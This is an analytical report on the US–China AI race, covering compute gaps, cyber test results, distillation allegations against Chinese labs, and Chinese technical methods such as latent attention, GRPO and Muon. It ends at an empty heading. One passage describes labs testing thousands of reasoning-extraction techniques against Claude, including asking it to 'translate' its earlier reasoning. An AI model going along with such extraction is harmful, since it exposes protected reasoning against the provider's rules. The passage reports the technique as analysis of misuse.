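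Moonshot's K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 also came third on an outside index, behind those two models.

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported very different results. The testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20.

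People can vote only on answers they can judge, which favours short tasks that both models can do. When both answers work, style and layout may decide the vote. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of head-to-head votes. Preference rankings can still help predict which models people will choose for everyday work, but they are a poor guide to which model can finish a long and difficult task.

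Cyber tests may instead exaggerate the general gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may explain K3's weak cyber results. American models refuse many requests to write attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would see few examples of that skill.

### What a tenfold compute gap predicts

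If the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold gap is equal to almost two years of growth:

log(10) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 1.9 years

The world's stock of compute may have grown more slowly in 2026, by about 2.5-fold, and at that rate the lag would be two and a half years. If ability depended only on compute, Chinese labs would now be releasing models about as good as OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Alibaba had already passed that level by July 2025.

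Compute growing 3.3-fold a year doubles in seven months, so the measured seven-month lag is what one would expect from a twofold gap in compute. Something else has to make up the remaining factor of five.

Part of that factor comes from the calculation's unrealistic assumption that a lab with the compute levels of two years ago must also use the methods of two years ago. Methods improve quickly, and most of them spread. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 14 points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a quarter of the training compute.

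Suppose that better methods triple what labs can get from each unit of compute every year, and that Chinese labs have the same methods as American ones. The frontier then advances as if compute were growing about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3), and the predicted lag falls by half:

log(10) ÷ log(3.3 × 3) ≈ 1 year

The threefold figure is only an assumption, and new methods don't reach every lab at once. But on these numbers, Chinese labs would need to get only about 2.6 times as much from their compute as American labs do to cut the lag from a year to seven months, which is much easier to believe than five times as much.

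### How labs with less compute keep up

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways labs with little compute can compete. They can invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or learn from other labs' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps rivals with more compute.

Epoch AI doubts that Chinese labs make up for their shortage of compute by inventing better methods. A shortage may push a lab to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several important efficiency methods. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and some methods give larger gains in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, both with plenty of compute, developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

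CAISI's cost comparison also suggests that Chinese models are not much more efficient than American models built for the same level of ability, though prices are only a rough guide to compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Copying an advance takes less compute than inventing it because the first lab runs the failed experiments, and later labs benefit from knowing that the approach works even when the details are secret. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

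Copying a new method could easily take half a year, because a lab has to work out how the method works, test it, and then train a model, and the training alone may take three months. If so, much of the measured lag is the time it takes to copy, and a Chinese lab with twice as many chips would still be several months behind as long as it waited for American labs to go first.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. American labs also read Chinese papers and use what they find.

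Distillation probably helps Chinese labs the most. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it could save a lab several times as much compute as the lab uses, but probably not ten times as much. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation. It beat other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Other improvements contributed too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation.

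Distilling a model takes little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models.

Distillation has limits, however. After training on R1's outputs, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 62% on a science test and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. Distillation also can't put a lab ahead of the model it is learning from.

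China could also stay close behind despite a large American lead in compute if it combined its chips. AI Futures Project forecasts that China will be three to six months behind through 2028 despite a fivefold American lead, partly because it expects China to combine most of its chips in one national project while American companies keep theirs separate. That may happen later, but it can't explain today's lag, because China has not combined its labs' chips and its leading developers still have only about a tenth as much compute as the American ones.

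### ByteDance and DeepSeek

Comparing China's own labs is a good test of how much compute matters. Pilz and Khan estimate that ByteDance has about 350,000 B300e and DeepSeek about 35,000. That tenfold gap is the same as the one between the leading American and Chinese developers.

ByteDance does not have the world's best models, though it would lead by about five months if a tenfold advantage in compute were worth even one year. If that advantage were worth two years, ByteDance's models would be two years ahead of DeepSeek's and well over a year ahead of the best American ones. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, and in 2026 the agency gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same rank among the Chinese models it had tested.

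ByteDance also needs chips to run Doubao for a huge number of users, so its advantage in research compute may be much smaller than tenfold. CAISI's tests have focused on open-weight models and may have missed a strong closed model from ByteDance. The comparison therefore shows that a company's total compute is a poor predictor of its models' quality, but it is weaker evidence about the compute available to researchers.

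American models show something similar. According to Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that export controls can slow a whole industry more easily than they can stop any one training run. A Chinese lab can collect enough chips to train one excellent model and still be unable to try as many ideas, train as many versions or serve as many customers as an American rival. Compute therefore explains why Chinese labs rarely reach a new capability first better than it explains how many months they take to follow.

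### What Chinese labs say about their chips

Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have publicly described compute shortages, according to David Feith in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

Executives have an interest in blaming a chip shortage, since it is a better excuse than weak research. Changes to their companies' plans are more convincing evidence. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and to return to its previous pace only in 2028.

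Some of the shortage comes from a lack of money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rhodium Group puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20% of the American level, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects financing to matter more than chip controls in the long run.

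Chinese companies spend 15 to 20% as much as American ones, so American companies spend about 5 to 7 times as much. That difference could account for much of a compute gap of around 10 to 1. The effects of lower spending and limited access to chips are hard to separate, because Chinese companies may also be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want.

### Is the lag widening?

The measurements up to October 2026 don't show clearly whether the lag in months is growing or shrinking. For open-weight models, Edwards and Emberson found a lag of four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 study. In cyber tasks, UK AISI found that the lag had fallen to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but those models come from different labs.

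The measured lag also depends on the timing of releases. CAISI tests Chinese models soon after they come out, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears. If Chinese labs are six months behind at each release and release a new leading model every three months, the lag varies between six and nine months even though neither country is gaining on the other.

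The gap in ability has probably grown since mid-2025. In July 2025, Qwen3-235B-Thinking was about 2 points behind Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost 9 points ahead of Qwen3-Max, and the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. A seven-month lag means a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster.

Recent reports predict that the lag will grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A lag of that size is plausible. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the compute gap would widen from about eightfold to elevenfold. Assuming, as before, that a tenfold gap produces a one-year lag, this would add a little under two months. Losing access to American models'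 outputs could add more.

Epoch AI also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It adds that American labs can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research, which could increase their lead in ability even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

The effect of November's rule on remote access won't show up in benchmarks for some time. Existing rentals can continue until February 2027, and models now in training will come out after that. The first Chinese models weakened by the loss of rented chips will probably appear in spring 2027 or later.

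## Are Chinese AI labs followers or innovators?

Chinese labs usually reach new capabilities after American ones, but they have invented some of the most useful published methods for building language models. They rely on American chips for training and probably get a lot of help from the outputs of American models.

Arguments over whether China "copies" or "innovates" tend to mix three questions: who reaches a capability first, who invents the methods, and who depends on someone else's hardware or model outputs. The answers can differ. DeepSeek has invented important methods while remaining months behind in capability. OpenAI, which has often come first, depends on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan.

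### Who reaches new capabilities first

The record on capabilities favours the follower view. The best Chinese models have trailed the frontier by around six or seven months in 2026. DeepSeek's own report on V4 puts the model three to six months behind, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 prompted the main dissent. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But British and American government tests soon showed that K3 was far behind in cyber tasks, and it was also weak at mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

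Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison than most benchmarks. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. DeepSeek matched them four months later, in November, with DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six problems. Although DeepSeek was later, it published its model's weights, which the American labs did not do.

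The AI results of autumn 2026 in mathematics and computer science came from American companies:

- OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate hard optimisation problems, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*.
- OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, according to Fortnow (2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation.
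- Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
- Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital (2026).

These results are strong evidence that American labs are ahead, because there were no existing answers to copy. They don't show that the lead has grown. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out in late October, so a Chinese lab with the usual lag would not produce something comparable until spring 2027. Some of the results also came from unreleased models, and large searches for proofs favour the labs with the most compute.

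The follower pattern is weaker outside language models. The Chinese company Kuaishou opened its video generator, Kling, to users in June 2024, six months before OpenAI released Sora. OpenAI had already demonstrated the capability with Sora in February, so China was first only in releasing a product.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. A lab that uses a rival's closed model normally sees only the text it writes. It therefore trains the student to find that text likely:

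loss = −Σ log P(teacher's next token | text so far)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the teacher's answers. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability the student gives to each token. Some researchers would call this training on synthetic data, but people in the US–China dispute also call it "distillation".

The most valuable text is the model's reasoning, the step-by-step working that comes before an answer, because it teaches the student model how to reach the answer as well as what the answer is. American labs therefore hide or summarise it, and distillers try to recover it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one lab that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Another lab asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

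A stronger model can also grade a student model's attempts, write practice problems or clean up training data, without writing any text for the student to copy. The student then learns partly from its own trial and error, so it isn't strictly limited to what the stronger model can do.

### What American companies and officials allege

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

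According to Lawfare, the company told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report named seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers for some of them. The table shows the five labs for which the report gave totals, along with daily averages calculated from those totals.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
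|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap. Even if all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges fell inside the later period, Alibaba must have generated at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. This is more than three times the earlier rate. Either the traffic surged around the time of the accusation, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

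The counts include more than distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, and most of Zhipu's exchanges went to cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Both uses helped the labs and broke Anthropic's rules, but asking Claude to fix a training script doesn't transfer Claude's abilities to another model.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If this is true, some of the usage attributed to Chinese models was usage of an American one.

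This probably didn't distort the usage figures much. If all 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges had been relayed requests as long as the average agent request on OpenRouter, they would have contained about 1 trillion tokens in two weeks. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was processing about 7 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter alone around that time, so the relays would have equalled at most about 7% of that traffic.

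The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said in a joint advisory that distilling American models is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

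OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot over K3. In July, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

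### How good is the evidence?

China's commerce ministry called the advisory's claims groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

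The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees, but the complaint is about fake accounts, stolen payment details and breaches of the terms of service.

During peer review for the journal *Nature*, DeepSeek said that R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, which makes wholesale copying less likely.

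Anthropic says it identified the labs through internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the records. It also competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the allegations are detailed, several American companies have made similar ones, and the accused firms have mostly stayed silent. Large-scale distillation very likely took place.

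The advisory is less careful than Anthropic's reports. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Some may have helped to train later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows other companies to train on its outputs.

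The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out distilled data. The figure isn't the full cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek's original report already said that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

The claim about K3 is harder to assess. The advisory says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's methods at length, but it mostly discusses Anthropic's Opus models and doesn't mention K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers said in July that the evidence against K3 was lacking and pointed to its technical innovations.

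### How much can distillation transfer?

DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that a small model improved much more when trained on a stronger model's outputs than when trained on problems with feedback on whether its answers were right. DeepSeek tried both methods on the same 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training on R1's outputs produced a model that solved 72.6% of the questions on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, while training with feedback produced one that solved 47%. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

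The labs almost certainly have enough text for this. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 100 billion tokens, as Epoch AI suggests they may have, they averaged about 7,700 tokens each. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens, 300 times as many as it took to transfer much of R1's reasoning.

More text doesn't help indefinitely, though. Distillation adds skills to a model that already has broad knowledge, and a lab still has to pay for the long initial training run that provides that knowledge. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have done much of that training itself. Epoch AI adds that models usually learn to reason in varied settings through large-scale practice, which requires building environments to practice in. It also says that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

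Nobody outside the labs can say how much worse a particular Chinese model would be without distillation. A model's results aren't much use as evidence, because both weak and strong results have been linked to distillation. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak cyber and mathematics results could be signs of distillation. But Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled another American lab's model for cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, which is strong at cyber tasks.

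### Does a regular lag point to copying?

The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a repeating cycle of distillation explains this consistent lag better than independent innovation does (Mahmood, 2026). In the proposed cycle, Chinese labs distill a newly released American model and then release their own.

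Some direct evidence supports this cycle. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

But a steady lag by itself is weak evidence of distillation, because any well-resourced lab in second place would probably lag steadily while it worked out the leader's methods. Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that the gap in compute has probably not changed much either.

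The spread of reasoning models is a useful test of whether Chinese labs are followers or innovators. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. Google followed in December, DeepSeek in January 2025 with R1, and xAI and Anthropic in February. DeepSeek's four-month delay is within the range of the American followers' delays, so it needs no special explanation. Mahmood acknowledges that R1 arrived before most American companies had publicly matched OpenAI.

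The lag hasn't been all that regular, either. Between 2023 and early 2026 it ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Capabilities that American labs withhold from the public would be a better test, because they are much harder to distil. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But according to Ruberry, Anthropic has warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. If so, Zhipu reached that level without a known chance to copy Mythos, though distilling other American models probably helped.

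Better defences against distillation should eventually provide another test. Kratsios argued in April that distilled abilities might not last as American labs got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the lag should grow. But the new rule on renting chips abroad will take effect at about the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 could have either cause.

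### Dependence on American chips

There is clearer evidence that Chinese labs depend on Nvidia than that they depend on distillation. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips significantly delayed V4, according to Lawfare. The White House has also accused Moonshot of getting access to banned Nvidia chips.

Training on Chinese chips is possible. In 2025 Huawei reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. But Huawei has a strong incentive to make its own chips work, and the Chinese labs with the best models still prefer Nvidia's when they can get them.

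American labs also depend on foreign suppliers, since most of their chips come from Taiwan. But nobody is trying to cut off OpenAI's supply, as Washington is trying to do to the Chinese labs.

The United States also depends on Chinese AI to some extent. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers at American companies regularly refer to Chinese open models in their papers. American patents almost never mention them, which the paper attributes partly to legal caution. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, so this dependence gives China much less leverage than chips give the United States.

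### DeepSeek's methods for cheaper models

The case for Chinese innovation is strongest in the technical papers, particularly DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) to shrink the KV cache, the memory a model keeps of earlier text. A model processes that text through many parallel "heads", each of which normally stores its own key and value for every token. DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so a standard cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (2 × 128 × 128). DeepSeek-V2 instead stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer, from which it can reconstruct each head's keys and values.

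Google researchers had already reduced the cache in 2019 and 2023 by making attention heads share keys and values. That tends to lower quality somewhat, whereas DeepSeek's large test model scored slightly higher with latent attention than with standard attention. Moonshot and the French company Mistral have adopted latent attention. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use Google's approach, and the leading American labs don't disclose what their closed models use.

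DeepSeek also changed the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. Google had developed that design for language models since 2017, usually with a few large experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) split them into many small ones. A model that uses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the model can use 8 of 64 for the same amount of arithmetic. That gives it about 4.4 billion combinations, so it can match experts to each token much more precisely.

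DeepSeek also added experts that every token uses, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. Microsoft researchers had tried something similar in 2022. DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation. Meta's Llama 4 later combined a shared expert with up to 128 others, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token. The field has clearly moved in DeepSeek's direction, though this doesn't prove that the American companies got the idea from DeepSeek.

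Sparse attention reduces a different part of the computation, the comparison of each new token with all the earlier ones. OpenAI published a sparse version in 2019 and Google another in 2020, but these mostly used fixed patterns to decide which tokens to skip. In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the start to choose the relevant parts itself, in a way that suits how AI chips read memory. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the attention step ran up to 9 times faster in the forward pass of training and up to 11.6 times faster when generating text, with no overall loss of quality. DeepSeek put a related method into its commercial models that autumn, and Zhipu adopted it for GLM-5. No leading American lab has said it uses DeepSeek's version.

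### Teaching models to reason

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is probably the Chinese method that has most clearly influenced American research. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. The usual method was PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO typically trains a second large model to predict how well an answer will do, which takes a lot of memory.

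Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed that second model in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO makes the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces the rare successes.

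GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. In 2019, Dutch researchers had already published a similar method that compared several attempts, but GRPO became a standard tool. Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on it for Olmo 3.

R1 showed what the method could do on a large scale. DeepSeek first trained a version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. OpenAI had reached this capability first with o1 but hadn't explained how. DeepSeek published a recipe that other labs could follow, and American academics and companies soon did.

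### Moonshot and the Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts every parameter separately. Muon instead computes one update for a whole table of parameters and evens it out so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan, an American researcher who later joined OpenAI, introduced Muon with collaborators in 2024 and showed that it worked on small models.

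Moonshot made Muon work on large models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su, Yao and colleagues (2025) added a term that keeps parameters from growing too large and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameter matrices. They estimated that Muon needed about 52% as much training compute as AdamW to reach the same result. Moonshot later fixed another source of instability and trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error.

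The claimed saving may be too high. In 2025, researchers at Stanford compared several optimisers with a carefully tuned AdamW and found that the best were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on very small models but only about 1.1 times faster on models with 1.2 billion parameters. DeepSeek still chose Muon for V4, and smaller American developers such as Essential AI and Arcee have used it too. Muon is an American invention that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, turned into a method for industrial-scale training, so neither "follower" nor "innovator" describes Moonshot's role very well.

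### The main advances of 2026

DeepSeek's V4 combined several methods for processing long texts. For a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs about 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and about 10% as much cache. V4.1 Flash processes most input with only half of its layers. This method resembles YOCO, a 2024 design from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, but DeepSeek applied the idea in one of the world's most heavily used models.

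V4 also uses a method with mostly Chinese origins. Residual connections, which carry information past each layer of a network unchanged, came from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing in 2015. ByteDance widened them into several parallel streams in 2024. Xie, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that this could make a large model unstable, with some signals growing about 3,000-fold as they passed through it. DeepSeek restricted how the streams could mix, which kept the growth to about 1.6-fold but added 6.7% to the training time. Its test model also scored higher on most benchmarks.

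Moonshot's K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. K3 also uses Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache in most layers with a fixed-size memory that the model keeps updating. In Moonshot's 2025 paper on the method, it cut the cache by up to 75% and made text generation up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. Kimi Delta Attention builds on Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia.

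Moonshot says K3's whole design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute, The Decoder reports. The number may be unreliable, because the comparison is Moonshot's own and "intelligence" has no standard unit. But the architecture is real, and Moonshot could not have got it from Claude's answers. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

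### Are these only efficiency gains?

Sceptics can reply, mostly correctly, that these methods make models cheaper without giving them new abilities. A shortage of chips plausibly explains this focus on efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that after the export controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways to save compute. The timing is consistent with the controls having caused the shift, but doesn't prove it.

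But efficiency gains can also lead to more capable models. A lab that needs half as much compute for the same result can use the rest to train a better model. The transformer, the American design behind nearly all language models, was partly an efficiency gain, because it let chips process a whole text in parallel. The better objection to calling Chinese labs innovators is that they haven't found a new way of improving models that compares with the transformer or OpenAI's reasoning models.

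Published papers also overstate how innovative Chinese labs are relative to American ones, because American labs have largely stopped publishing important methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's architecture, training method and size. In February 2024, Google announced a model that could read a million tokens, almost a year before MiniMax and Alibaba released theirs, but it never fully explained how the model worked. American labs may have discovered some of DeepSeek's methods earlier without publishing them.

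Inventions can't be counted by country when labs keep methods secret. An earlier secret version wouldn't make a Chinese invention less original, since DeepSeek couldn't have read an unpublished method. Other researchers can build only on work they can see, so a published method may help the field more than an earlier secret one.

Crediting inventions to countries is awkward because researchers move between them. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China.

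### The verdict on each test

There is strong evidence that Chinese labs are followers on capabilities. To change that conclusion, a Chinese lab would have to be the first to reach several important abilities, on tests it didn't choose, and not just top one ranking of website designs.

Chinese AI labs are innovators in methods. DeepSeek is one of the most inventive labs that still publish, and Moonshot is good at making promising ideas work at large scale. Whether American labs invent more overall is unknown, but they probably do, given their lead in capabilities and the compute they have for experiments.

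Chinese AI labs rely on the United States far more than American labs rely on them. Their dependence on Nvidia for training is well documented. They very likely also depend substantially on the outputs of American models. US agencies say this is the core of Chinese development, but nobody has shown that it is. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also invented methods, most of which would have been of no use to a lab that only copied.

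## Which matters more in the US–China race, the compute lead or the usage lead?

The compute lead matters more if the race is to build the most capable AI, and it will matter even more if AI takes over much of the research. The usage lead matters more for world market share, but it is easier to lose and has brought Chinese companies little money so far. For economic growth, the most important factor is probably how much a country's own businesses use AI, whoever made the models, and neither lead measures that.

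Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that calling the contest a race wrongly suggests a finish line. It describes four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how widely its own economy uses AI, how much of the world runs on its technology, and how well its politics cope with the upheaval from AI. Anthropic ranks capability first but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

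Kyle Chan gives that possibility more weight in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a House committee. He thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, mattered. But Chinese policymakers mostly want AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and government services. They are running several separate races in efficient models, adoption, and robots and other physical products.

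### How a compute lead could compound

More chips let a lab run more experiments, train larger models, and run more AI agents, which now do some of the research. Anthropic argues that a compute lead grows into a lead in methods, because more experiments produce better methods, and the better models that result help build their successors.

A simple equation shows why the agents matter so much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

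pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose an American lab has ten times as much research compute (chips used to test ideas) as a Chinese lab with equally good staff. If people do all the research, the American lab's software progress (improvement in its methods for building models) is 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If AI agents do all the research, and each lab runs as many as its chips allow, the American lab also has ten times the labour, so its software progress is ten times as fast.

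Ten is an upper limit, since ten agents working in parallel rarely get ten times as much done as one. The equation also leaves out copying, which is how Chinese labs have stayed within six or seven months of the frontier. Still, automation makes research depend more on chips and less on people, and China has enough good researchers but too few chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

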